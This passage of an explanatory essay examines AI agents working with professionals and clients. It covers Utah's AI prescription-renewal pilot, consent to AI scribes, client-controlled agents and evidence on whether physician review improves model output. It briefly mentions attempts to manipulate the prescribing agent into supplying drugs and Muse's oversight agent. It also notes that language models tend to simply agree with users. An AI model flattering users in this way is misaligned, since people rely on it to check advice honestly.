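The board's position also has a weakness, because it describes what a renewal should involve, while the state says doctors often approve renewals quickly from a queue. If the state is right, an agent that asks every patient about side effects might catch problems that a hurried doctor misses. A fair test would measure how often the agent and ordinary renewals each leave a patient on the wrong drug, but the pilot compares the agent only with physicians who know they are evaluating it.

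Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the Utah Medical Board, told officials in March, "I'm just very afraid that nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths." Since then, the state has given critics some of what they asked for by removing one drug from the list, beginning an independent evaluation and asking the board to help assess the data. At the board's June 2026 meeting, a representative of the national federation of state medical boards said the federation's guidance treats AI as a tool that assists a clinician, and that the federation had written none for AI that acts autonomously.

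### Whether renewals are only the beginning

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of American doctors, is more worried about what the pilot could lead to. Its chief executive, John Whyte, has said that AI without physician input "poses serious risks to patients and physicians alike". He called the pilot a "slippery slope" in remarks to the *Wall Street Journal* and asked whether diagnostic tests would follow prescriptions, according to Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026).

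Agents may well take on more kinds of cases. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told the Associated Press that he envisions agents ordering tests and interpreting the results, so that each doctor could manage thousands more patients. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot with another company, Nolla Health, whose agent can prescribe certain acne creams to adults who have never used them. The agent assesses photographs of the patient's face, and physicians check its prescriptions at first. The state's presentation mentions about 40 further proposals. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on.

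Gradually extending an agent's powers is a problem only if each step makes the next one easier to take without evidence. An acne cream is a new prescription, which the Doctronic contract forbids, but a bad choice of cream does much less harm than a wrongly renewed blood thinner. It is reasonable to extend an agent's powers according to how much harm a mistake would do. It would be less reasonable to cite the renewal pilot as proof that agents can prescribe, since the pilot's agent has yet to renew anything without a physician's approval.

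Critics also fear that people with addictions could manipulate the agent into approving drugs a doctor would refuse, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). Excluding controlled substances removes most of the incentive, and a fixed rule is a much stronger safeguard here than the agent's judgement. The state says outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but that hard limits prevent it from supplying controlled drugs whatever the user types.

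Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, is less hostile to the pilot. A summary of her article, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), calls its safeguards "meaningful", and the state lists her among its advisers. But Mello warns of "scope creep", by which she means that once an organisation has accepted an AI system, the vendor can change it substantially without the same scrutiny. This is a serious problem for staged review, because the 250 cases test one version of the agent, and replacing the underlying model in effect creates a different one. The contract requires the state's written approval for changes to the proposal, but it also promises "continuous system optimization". A stricter contract would return the agent to stage one after any major change.

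Mello also finds the contract unclear about who is accountable if the agent's mistakes injure patients. The contract preserves patients' right to sue, and Doctronic carries malpractice insurance. Yet in its terms of service, the company stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May the state proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals, arguing that the company is exercising clinical judgement.

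The contract also gives an odd protection to the clinician named as prescriber on each renewal. The state promises not to discipline clinicians merely for filling that role in reliance on the agent, provided they have no direct contact with the patient. In the first stage a physician has at least read the case, but in the third, most prescriptions would carry the name of someone who never looked at them. The pharmacist and the patient would see a doctor's name without getting a doctor's judgement, which is mainly what the name normally signifies.

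In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that agents which do a clinician's work should first meet common standards, as clinicians do before they are licensed (Bressman, 2026). Utah is considering a similar approach, including a "digital residency" monitored by the state. The three stages already resemble a residency, in which a young doctor earns independence under supervision. Unlike the agent, however, a resident has already passed the same examinations as her peers and is not owned by the hospital that trains her.

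### Handing a customer over to an employee

Companies use the same arrangement in customer service, where a mistake is usually easier to undo. An agent at a bank might answer questions about balances and card limits and pass other customers to an employee. Its triggers are much like Utah's: the customer asks for a person, the subject is one the bank reserves for employees, such as suspected fraud or a refund above a certain amount, or the agent has failed to understand the customer after a couple of attempts. The first two still work when the agent is overconfident. The third depends on the agent detecting its own failure, so a bank should not rely on it where a mistake would be expensive.

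The employee then needs enough context to carry on. Suppose a customer says that a shop has charged her card twice. The employee should see that the agent has confirmed her identity, which two payments she means, what the agent has checked, and whether it has promised her a refund. A full transcript contains all this but takes time to read while she waits. A short summary is quicker to read, but it should also state what the agent failed to find out, as with the briefs that Chen's cosmetic medicine agent writes for specialists.

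The quality of the handover affects how much work the agent saves. Suppose 72 of 100 customers have simple questions that take an employee 5 minutes each, and 28 have hard ones that take 15. (The split is Utah's, and the times are invented.) Employees working alone would need 780 minutes. An agent that settles all the simple questions saves 360 of them, or 46%, although it handles 72% of the customers. If each of the other 28 customers then spends 3 minutes repeating to an employee what they told the agent, the saving falls to 35%. The employees also lose the easy conversations between the hard ones, which makes their remaining work more tiring.

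Utah's figures show three ways a handover can fail, all of which can also happen in customer service. The agent can escalate too readily, as in the 31% of escalations that physicians thought overcautious. It can also escalate too rarely, as in the 9% of recommended renewals where the physician wanted more information. The third failure, which is easier to overlook, is that people can leave without getting a prescription or reaching a doctor, as many who asked Doctronic for a renewal may have done. A company that counts every conversation without an employee as a success would miss this failure, so it needs to ask some of those customers afterwards whether they got what they came for.

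## The case for giving the client control of the agent

In the arrangements described so far, a professional or an organisation directs the agent and decides how much say the client has. Even a company that asks its customers whether they got what they came for decides by itself how its agent treats them. People who want the client in control argue that the meeting takes place for her benefit and that her money, private history or body is at stake. She also bears most of the harm if the agent repeats a secret or acts on a mistake.

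Supporters of client control also argue that an agent run only by the professional makes an unequal relationship more unequal. The professional already knows more about the subject and usually asks the questions. The agent also gives the professional a record of everything the client said, an analysis of it and suggestions for what to say next, while the client has only her memory of the conversation.

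Client control can mean four different things. A client may refuse or pause the agent, question it herself, decide what it passes on to the professional, or bring her own agent. Refusing takes only a word, but running an agent takes time, some skill and usually a contract with a technology company, so an argument for one of these powers may not support the others. None of them lets the client overrule the professional's judgement, so a patient who controls an agent still can't order it to prescribe.

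### Refusing an AI note-taker

Patients most often face the choice with AI scribes, which transcribe a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. Scribes take a smaller part in the conversation than the agents in the bank, but they record all of it. In Australia, the share of general practitioners using one rose from 22% in August 2024 to 40% in November 2025, according to *Off the Record*, a 2026 report by the campaign group Digital Rights Watch. In the United States, nearly a third of physician practices use them, according to KFF Health News' *AI scribes are changing medical care*.

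Doctors have good reasons for wanting a scribe. Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, interviewed 17 family doctors around Toronto who had used one. Ten said they listened more attentively now that they could look at the patient instead of a screen, and twelve said their mental load was lighter. Some patients probably learned more too, because doctors had to say aloud what an examination showed for the software to record it. The time saved seems to be a smaller benefit. Digital Rights Watch cites a study of five American hospitals in which scribes cut documentation time by about 10% and led to one extra visit every two weeks.

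American doctors commonly ask for verbal permission to use a scribe at the start of an appointment, though state laws differ. The patient can ask for a pause at any point, and if she declines, the doctor will probably type notes instead. In England, clinicians do not need a patient's explicit consent to use a scribe for her own care, according to NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, but they should respect her wishes if she objects.

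Asking patients properly takes time. One doctor at a rural walk-in clinic told Huang and colleagues that explaining the scribe to a new patient took two to five minutes of a ten- to fifteen-minute appointment. The same doctor did not feel able to fully answer patients' questions about data storage.

A short explanation is quicker and wins more agreement, partly because it leaves out details people would object to. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 103 patients of a New York health system who had encountered an AI scribe. Given a brief description of the software, 84 agreed to its use. Only 57 agreed when the description also covered the AI features, data storage and the companies involved. But the paper also cites a report from the Kaiser Permanente health system in California, where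 fewer than 0.5% of patients refused after seeing a sign or hearing a standard explanation.

Refusing is easy in an anonymous survey, but a patient in the consulting room has to turn down the person whose help she needs. "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" one New York physician asked. The low refusal rate among the Kaiser patients therefore cannot show that nearly everyone would agree if they knew more and felt free to refuse, though many no doubt liked the idea or did not care. In a smaller survey, *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* (2026), only 26 of 54 patients said they would be likely to opt in, and 24 wanted clinicians to ask them every time.

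A patient who has agreed to a scribe may change her mind during the appointment. In the New York survey, 36 patients said they would be more likely to censor themselves about mental health with a scribe listening, and 42 said the same about sexual health. One Toronto doctor described a man who did not want a sensitive matter recorded, even though the doctor had promised to delete the recording. The doctor thought the man did not want anybody else to form an opinion of him. Unlike a promise to delete the recording, pausing the scribe meets that objection.

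Some doctors leave the scribe off when they expect a difficult conversation, without telling the patient. This is considerate, and a doctor who has known a patient for years may judge her feelings better than any agent could. But the patient then depends on the doctor's guess about her feelings, and she may not know there was anything to decide.

### The Australian campaign for a right to refuse

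Consent means little if refusing ends the appointment. Information Age's *Patients deserve right to refuse AI scribes, watchdog warns* reports that in August 2025 an Australian AI expert declined an AI scribe at her child's medical appointment and was told she was "welcome to seek an alternative provider". In 2026 it emerged that a Melbourne psychiatrist had refused to see a patient who would not agree to one. New Atlas' *AI medical scribe consent raises patient rights concerns* describes a doctor who would not hold the consultation without the scribe and said nothing was recorded. Software cannot transcribe sound it has not captured, so the doctor probably meant that nobody kept the audio.

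In July 2026 Digital Rights Watch began a campaign for a legal right to refuse AI scribes without losing care. It had found that fewer than 7% of the medical providers using scribes mentioned them in their privacy policies. The group's *New report finds AI scribe industry operating with no meaningful oversight* (2026) lists its other demands, including that the agency that oversees medical devices regulate scribes and that a privacy assessment take place before a clinic introduces one. Tom Sulston, the group's head of policy, told New Atlas that consent is not valid when the alternative is losing treatment.

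Patients don't choose a clinic's billing software either, and a doctor could fairly say that those who object to it are free to go elsewhere. That argument is weaker for a scribe, because it may record things that a patient has told nobody else, and because going elsewhere is a poor option for someone who has waited months for a psychiatrist. A single refusal also adds fairly little work for the doctor, who has to type the notes for that visit and will spend more of the appointment looking at a screen. It is hard to see why a patient who accepts that reduced attention should lose the appointment as well.

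It is less clear what she has refused. Some of the Toronto doctors dictated to the scribe after the patient had left, in some cases recounting the entire consultation. A patient who refuses only the recording could therefore still have her case dictated to the same software after she leaves. The campaign's petition, Digital Rights Watch's *Right to Refuse AI Scribes in Healthcare*, calls for a right to refuse AI summaries as well as transcription. That would close the legal gap, though a patient who has gone home can't check what her doctor dictates.

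### Questioning the agent and deciding what it shares

A client who refuses an agent is protected from it but gets none of its help. *In the Middle, Not on Top* (Gong, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes CLEAR, an agent that helps patients and clinicians exchange messages outside appointments. CLEAR is designed for places where a clinician may see 40 to 80 patients a day, for five to seven minutes each.

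A patient who goes home unsure about a change in her medicine can ask CLEAR to put the instructions in simpler words, explain a medical term or help her draft a question she hesitated to ask in the clinic. The clinician then reads a short summary of what she is unsure about and responds. The researchers describe CLEAR as "in the middle, not on top", meaning that it does not make medical decisions or reply in the clinician's place.

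Gong and colleagues studied the needs of 6 clinicians and 20 patients, and then tried the system with 8 clinicians and 20 patients. Patients felt safer asking the agent questions they feared were too basic or repetitive, or would take up too much of the clinician's time. They could work out before the next appointment, rather than during it, what they did not understand. Clinicians said they needed less preparation. A patient who saw several clinicians in turn did not have to repeat her story to each one, because the system stored messages and summaries.

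The participants' experience also suggested risks. CLEAR's consistent wording could make a clinician's provisional opinion look settled. A summary could become the accepted account of a patient's illness even though it left out her doubts. Something she disclosed once could also reach clinicians she had never meant to tell.

This short workshop paper describes what participants said, with no counts, measurements or comparison with ordinary messaging. Patients reported more confidence in their understanding, but a fluent explanation can raise confidence even when it is wrong. The study provides stronger evidence that patients want somewhere private to ask questions than that they understand their treatment better afterwards.

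Patients asked CLEAR the questions they were embarrassed to ask a clinician. The clinician then received a summary of their uncertainties, which conflicts with that wish for privacy. Gong and colleagues recommend that designers let patients control what such a system shares and keeps, but they do not report testing this.

A simple form of client control would show the patient the agent's summary and let her delete lines before it went to the clinician. g-AMIE, Google's interviewing agent, already reads its summary back to patients for correction, but they cannot withhold any of the transcript from the physician. A patient might delete something important, such as the fact that she has stopped taking her pills, but she can already keep that from her clinician by not mentioning it. She may be more willing to tell an agent if she decides what it passes on. If the summary carried a note that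 the patient had edited it, the clinician would know not to treat it as complete.

### Bringing an agent of one's own

Even an agent that lets the patient edit its summaries belongs to the clinic, and some clients will prefer one that works for them. In *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ranisch and Salloch (2026) consider what would happen if patients had personal health agents that advised them at any hour and drew on years of information about them. Such an agent could narrow the gap in knowledge between patient and physician and let them make decisions on more equal terms. Hospitals have tested few agents of this kind, so Ranisch and Salloch reason from earlier changes in medicine, a method they call "informed speculation".

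They also foresee drawbacks for the patient. The agent needs her records and data from her devices, so she may have to give up privacy to get better care. When the agent disagrees with her physician, she and the physician must spend part of a short appointment working out why. Current language models also tend to agree with their users, so if she uses the agent to check her physician's advice, the agent may only repeat her own opinion.

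Ranisch and Salloch expect the triad of patient, physician and AI to become "polyadic", with several agents taking part, some of them from clinics or insurers. A coordinating program might then settle disagreements between the agents in the background. The patient would own only one of the agents and would not see their discussion.

Chung and colleagues prefer one agent that everyone shares. In their invented case, Alex, a 16-year-old with kidney disease, has to eat less salt. His parent gets meal plans from a chatbot, but the plans don't fit the family's budget or tastes. Alex eats chips after practice, the family plays down such lapses at home, and by the next visit the diet is failing. A shared agent would log his meals, ask when the diet was hardest to follow, and give the family and the clinic the same summary.

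The clinic would probably learn more this way. But Alex may not want his parent to read about the chips, and he could easily stop logging them. A shared agent therefore needs rules about what each person may keep private. The client's side may also consist of two people who want different things, so giving "the client" control does not settle which of them has it.

Outside medicine, people already send agents to deal with companies for them. Meta's personal agent, Muse, launched in September 2026 and can telephone American businesses to book appointments or collect quotes. One Meta researcher reported that Muse had worked through a company's phone menu, waited on hold and resolved a problem with a representative. But another employee found that his insurer kept hanging up when it heard an AI, according to The Business Times' *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent,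 Muse*.

To get around such problems, Meta gave half its employees a version that could pass calls to human contractors. An executive wrote that having people make the calls could raise the success rate to 95–98%. Employees objected that contractors might learn private information, and some said testers did not always know beforehand that a person would make their call, according to Digital Trends' *Meta’s Muse says it’s AI*. The executive admitted that Meta should have disclosed the arrangement properly and said the company had withdrawn it for now.

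Google did something similar with Duplex, an earlier calling agent. Shivam recalls in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* that in 2019 about a quarter of Duplex calls began with a human voice and 15% of the others needed human help, so people took part in roughly 36% of the calls.

Muse's user decides what to ask for, but a business can refuse to deal with her agent, and Meta decides who or what carries out the request. Reuters reporter Katie Paul reported at the launch that Meta had built in a second agent, which monitors Muse's planned actions and sometimes makes it ask permission first. This protects the user from a purchase she didn't want, but it doesn't help her find out that a stranger in a call centre has read her request.

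A client's own agent looks most useful before and after a meeting, when she can prepare questions or check the advice at her own pace. During the meeting, the professional may ignore the agent, and using it involves a company with its own interests in the conversation.

### Clients who struggle to use an agent

Any control beyond refusal assumes that clients can operate the agent. The 24 bank clients whom Eckhardt and colleagues observed had trouble doing so, only partly because they had mistaken expectations of it.

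The researchers also blame the setting. Someone who owns a smart speaker knows it is there to take her orders. In a bank, the adviser leads and the client mostly answers, so the client may not realise she can address the agent, or may think it rude to interrupt.

These results are a good reason not to just put an agent on the table and announce that the client is in charge. They are weaker evidence that clients could never learn to use it, since the agent was unfamiliar to them. Practice would help, although advisers will always get far more of it. The results also lend some support to client control. If clients hold back because they are used to waiting for the adviser, the imbalance between the two is one reason clients use the agent badly.

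### People who want the agent to act for them

Other clients could direct an agent but would rather not. In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025) showed storyboards about agents in the home to 16 older adults who considered themselves healthy, and similar ones to nine people with memory problems, each accompanied by a family caregiver. In one story, a man with memory problems tries to leave the house while his wife is out shopping. The agent locks the door and sends her a message.

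The healthy participants wanted an agent that stayed in the background and followed orders. One 71-year-old man said it "can only do what you tell 'em". Participants with memory problems wanted it to take the initiative, for instance by telling a participant's children when the participant began to make mistakes with money. They also hoped it would speak up for their wishes once they no longer could. The caregivers also wanted control, because they felt responsible for what happened.

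The participants were reacting to stories, not using an agent. The two groups saw different versions of the stories, one with healthy characters and one with characters who had memory problems, which may explain some of the difference in their answers. The people with memory problems spoke with their caregivers present, so they may have been reluctant to complain about their families. Even so, one woman worried that an agent could "rat you out" by telling her children how she had been driving.

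People can want an agent to act without wanting to give up control of it. A 70-year-old woman with memory problems wanted to include the agent in her legal papers, with instructions about her last days, and compared this to making a will. She was trying to direct it in advance, while she still could. But healthy people, who are best placed to give such instructions, often resisted having an agent, and many worried that adopting one would make dementia more likely.

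### What better design and defaults can do

Supporters of client control can reply that good design would remove many of these obstacles. Default settings can protect a client who never changes them. The agent could leave recording off until she agrees, stop whenever she asks in ordinary words, and show her each summary before sending it. An adviser could open the meeting by inviting her to ask the agent something, so that she knows she may. A shared display, such as the tabletop that the bank prototype Mo uses, would let her see what the agent is doing.

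Lawrence and colleagues propose a similar approach for scribes. Patients would receive information before the visit and confirm their choice when they arrived. They could agree to a scribe at routine appointments but refuse one at appointments about mental health. One patient in the survey suggested that the front desk ask, so that patients wouldn't have to refuse the doctor in person.

But whoever chooses the defaults has much of the control. Kaiser's figures suggest that nearly all patients accept the defaults a health system sets. If a bank or a software company sets defaults to suit itself, the client can be formally in control while the organisation still gets what it wanted. Regulators therefore have a reason to set the few defaults on which interests conflict most, such as whether recording starts without permission and whether a patient who refuses can lose her appointment.

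Clients may also switch off something that protects them. An investor who finds risk warnings tiresome could silence them, perhaps encouraged by an adviser who has a risky fund to sell. The bank could let her turn off the spoken warnings but still show them in writing before any trade.

For people who expect their memory to fail, the defaults could include instructions for later. A client could choose which relative may change the agent's settings and which matters that relative may not see. Someone, probably a doctor, would still have to judge when she can no longer decide for herself.

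## Does a professional's review make the result better?

Every arrangement that keeps a professional in charge relies on the professional's review removing more errors than it adds. Reviewers do add errors, as when a doctor replaces a correct diagnosis with a wrong one or a bank adviser deletes a warning that the client needed. Whether review improves the result depends on how often the agent is wrong, how many of its errors the reviewer catches, and how many of its correct outputs the reviewer spoils.

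### The error rate at which review stops helping

Suppose the agent is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer catches and corrects a share *c* of those errors, and spoils a share *f* of the correct outputs. After review, the share of wrong results is:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The left-hand part counts errors the reviewer misses, and the right-hand part counts errors the reviewer introduces. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a reviewer who catches half of all errors and spoils 3% of correct outputs.

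| Agent's error rate | Errors missed | Errors introduced | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0% | 2.7% | 7.7% |
| 5.7% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 5.7% |
| 3% | 1.5% | 2.9% | 4.4% |

The same reviewer improves the weakest agent's results but makes the best agent's worse, because an agent that is right 97% of the time leaves few errors to catch and many correct outputs to spoil. Review helps only if the agent's error rate is above *f* / (*c* + *f*), which is about 5.7% here. As agents improve, reviewers therefore have to become more accurate or intervene less often to avoid making results worse.

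The formula counts all errors equally, although some are much more serious than others. With the 3% agent, the reviewer removes 1.5 errors per 100 cases and adds 2.9. Review would still reduce total harm if the errors removed were, on average, more than about twice as serious as those added.

Agreement rates don't measure *c* or *f*. Utah's physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the agent recommended, but they may have missed errors in some of those renewals. Measuring *c* and *f* requires knowing the right answers, so much of the best evidence comes from test cases.

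### Physicians and language models, together and apart

One recent experiment gives enough detail to fill in the formula. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 exam-style questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw the answer from CORA, a program that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. After seeing it, they could change their own answer.

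Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, so CORA helped. But the published counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%.

Treating each physician's final answer as a review of CORA's gives these results:

| | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 644 | 577 | 67 |
| CORA wrong | 92 | 31 | 61 |

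The physicians corrected 34% of CORA's errors but gave a wrong final answer in 10% of the cases where CORA was right, so the error rate rose from 12.5% to 17.4%. At those rates, review would reduce errors only if CORA were wrong in more than about 24% of cases. Most of the new errors came from too little trust in CORA, because in 61 of the 67 cases the physician had started with a wrong answer and did not adopt CORA's correct one.

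The physicians were answering questions, not approving a draft for a patient, and might take more care when a real patient is involved. They also had no information that CORA lacked. On the other hand, CORA used a fairly weak model, Llama-4 Scout. With GPT-5, the same system answered 93% of a larger set of such questions correctly, which left less for a reviewer to improve.

Randomised trials with written cases show a similar pattern. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a customised GPT-4 with 70 American physicians. The physician and the model each analysed the case, and the model then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Some physicians saw the model's analysis before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards. An earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues,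 2024), gave physicians ordinary access to GPT-4.

| Average score | Physician alone | Physician with model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology questions, 2026 | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Written cases, model's analysis first, 2026 | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Written cases, physician's analysis first, 2026 | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Written cases, ordinary access to GPT-4, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 92% |

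In the 2024 trial, access to the model made no significant difference to physicians' scores, even though the model alone did far better than the physicians. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and a similar model, and attribute their better result to the structured comparison of the two analyses. In their study, physicians with the model scored slightly lower than the model alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

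A voice assistant that listens to the consultation is closer to the agents in this debate. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations that 13 Spanish family doctors held with simulated patients. In about half of them, the assistant displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask during the conversation. The doctors could list up to three diagnoses, and the list included the right one in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it. Consultations with the assistant took about 11% longer.

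The doctors also made the same mistakes as the assistant more often when they could see its suggestions. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations with the suggestion on screen and 38.8% with it hidden, though that difference could be due to chance. The cases were deliberately hard, and the doctors without the assistant could not look anything up. The company that makes the assistant employs one of the researchers.

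### What several hundred experiments show

The trials address both whether professionals do better with an agent and whether agents do better with a reviewer, two questions that people often confuse. The first matters to someone who wants an agent to act on a professional's command, and the second to someone who defends sign-off.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which would put the average assisted person ahead of about 70% of unassisted people. But where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

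The same researchers had found this pattern in 2024, in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that mostly used older kinds of AI. People and AI together beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of whichever was better alone by 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the 2024 result depended on who was better at the task. Adding the AI improved on people's performance by 0.46 when people were better, but adding people reduced the AI's performance by 0.54 when the AI was better.

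*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the losses in the 2024 analysis came from decision-making, while people and AI did well together at creating content. Among studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, it found no overall gain or loss. The 2026 analysis found the loss again in an almost entirely different set of studies, which suggests that it persisted with newer AI.

These averages cover very different tasks, from medical decisions to creative work, and few of the experiments resemble a physician approving a message to a patient. AI agents also did most of the work for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only small samples of it. However, medical studies have had similar results. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a separate meta-analysis, found that clinicians with a model did not always outperform the model alone.

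The evidence therefore supports giving professionals an agent more strongly than it supports having them review a good agent's work. But most of these experiments give the person and the AI the same information. A doctor who examines a patient, or an adviser who has known a client for years, may notice something the agent could not have known. Review should help most in such cases and least when the reviewer only rereads what the agent wrote, as when physicians edited g-AMIE's notes and worsened the diagnosis more often than they improved it.

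### Letting the agent check the professional

If people add little by checking a good agent, the professional could decide first and have the agent check the decision. Viewed as a check on the dermatology physicians' answers, CORA helped them correct 51% of their wrong answers and led them to change only 4% of their right answers to wrong ones.

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tried a tool called AI Consult with real patients. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. The tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads the notes as the officer types them. It shows a green tick if it finds nothing wrong, a yellow bell for moderate concerns, and a red alert for serious ones. The officer must read a red alert before continuing but may disregard it.

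*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI support tool over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who read a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. That group made one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits. These figures imply that clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in roughly a third of visits, so even an imperfect checker can prevent many errors.

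The tool's design also mattered. An earlier version gave feedback only when the clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits, so Penda made the new version run automatically. Penda also found that warnings had to arrive before the clinician explained the plan to the patient, because clinicians were uncomfortable taking back what they had just said. An agent that checks a bank adviser would have the same problem if it objected to a fund after the adviser had recommended it.

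Fewer errors in the notes did not clearly lead to healthier patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda to work with or without the tool and followed more than 9,000 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

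The tool may still have prevented some harm. Most patients recover from minor illnesses even after a mistake, so a two-week trial can easily miss the benefit of catching a rare, serious mistake. One clinical officer told WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that the tool had prompted her to refer a baby with a heart defect she would otherwise have missed. But the first study measured what clinicians wrote, and a tool that reads their notes can improve the notes more easily than patients' health.

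A clinician with the final say can reject good advice as well as bad. Agweyu and colleagues also had experts examine 1,000 red alerts. The experts considered 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, but clinicians fully followed only 195, partly followed 573 and disregarded 232. The experts judged that clinicians had no good reason for their response in 716 cases.

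Evidence from customer service suggests that an assistant that suggests replies helps the least experienced staff most. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support employees as their company gradually introduced such an assistant. Employees with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Newer and less skilled employees became faster and better, while the most skilled gained a little speed and lost a little quality. A company that gives everyone the same assistant may therefore serve its best employees' customers slightly less well.

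*Advising Agent for Service-Providing Live-Chat Operators* (Aviv, Oshrat and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which people played operators who advised two or three clients at once on student loans. The operators found the work less taxing when an agent suggested what to ask or say next. Their sessions were also shorter, though mostly not by a statistically significant amount. The researchers did not examine the effect on clients, so the study does not show whether the clients got better advice.

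### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

Reviewers miss errors partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong. This bias predates language models. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

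*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested for the bias in 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

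Physicians with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the flawed cases account for the whole difference, the physicians lost about 28 points on each of those cases. They did not have to use the recommendations, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

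The trial shows that training does not make physicians immune to bad advice. It is a weaker guide to the harm to expect in practice, because a good model makes serious errors in far fewer than half of cases. If wrong advice lowers performance by 28 points and the model is wrong 5% of the time, the average loss is 1.4 points, which the benefit of the model's correct advice could easily outweigh. But rare errors may also be harder to catch, because a physician who has approved 200 good drafts in a row has little reason to suspect the next. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

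Pathologists assisted by an accurate model rarely adopted its errors in a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and in 12 readings the pathologists were less accurate because they adopted its error. Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, does limited damage when the agent is seldom wrong.

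The bias may also be weaker in ordinary practice than in experiments designed to provoke it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some physicians received material from a chatbot before seeing the patient. The researchers used software to try to distinguish these physicians' notes from those of physicians without the material, and the software did little better than chance. This is good evidence that the physicians were not simply copying the chatbot. It can't rule out that they occasionally adopted a wrong idea from it, because that would barely change the average note.

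Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake of giving too little weight to good advice, which is called automation neglect. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists in which the AI read chest X-rays better than 78% of them by one common measure, yet showing them its output did not improve their accuracy on average. The clinicians at Penda who disregarded valid alerts acted similarly.

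This makes it hard to improve review by changing how much professionals trust the agent. A warning that AI makes mistakes might help them catch more errors (raising *c*) but also lead them to reject more correct outputs (raising *f*), which could make the result worse. A useful remedy has to help reviewers tell right answers from wrong ones.

Explanations and citations may help professionals judge an agent's answer, but they can also mislead them. When CORA was right and the physician wrong, physicians adopted its answer in 77% of cases if they thought a citation supported it, and in 34% if they did not. When CORA was wrong and the physician right, physicians kept their own answer in 92% of cases if they saw no citation supporting CORA's answer, but in only 35% if they thought one did. The 35% figure comes from just 23 cases, but it suggests that errors are most dangerous when a source seems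 to support them.

*AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in another experiment, by Jabbour and colleagues, visual explanations did not protect clinicians from systematically biased advice. Vaccaro and colleagues did find larger gains over people working alone in studies where the AI gave explanations, but those studies may have differed in other ways.

### Less time and less practice

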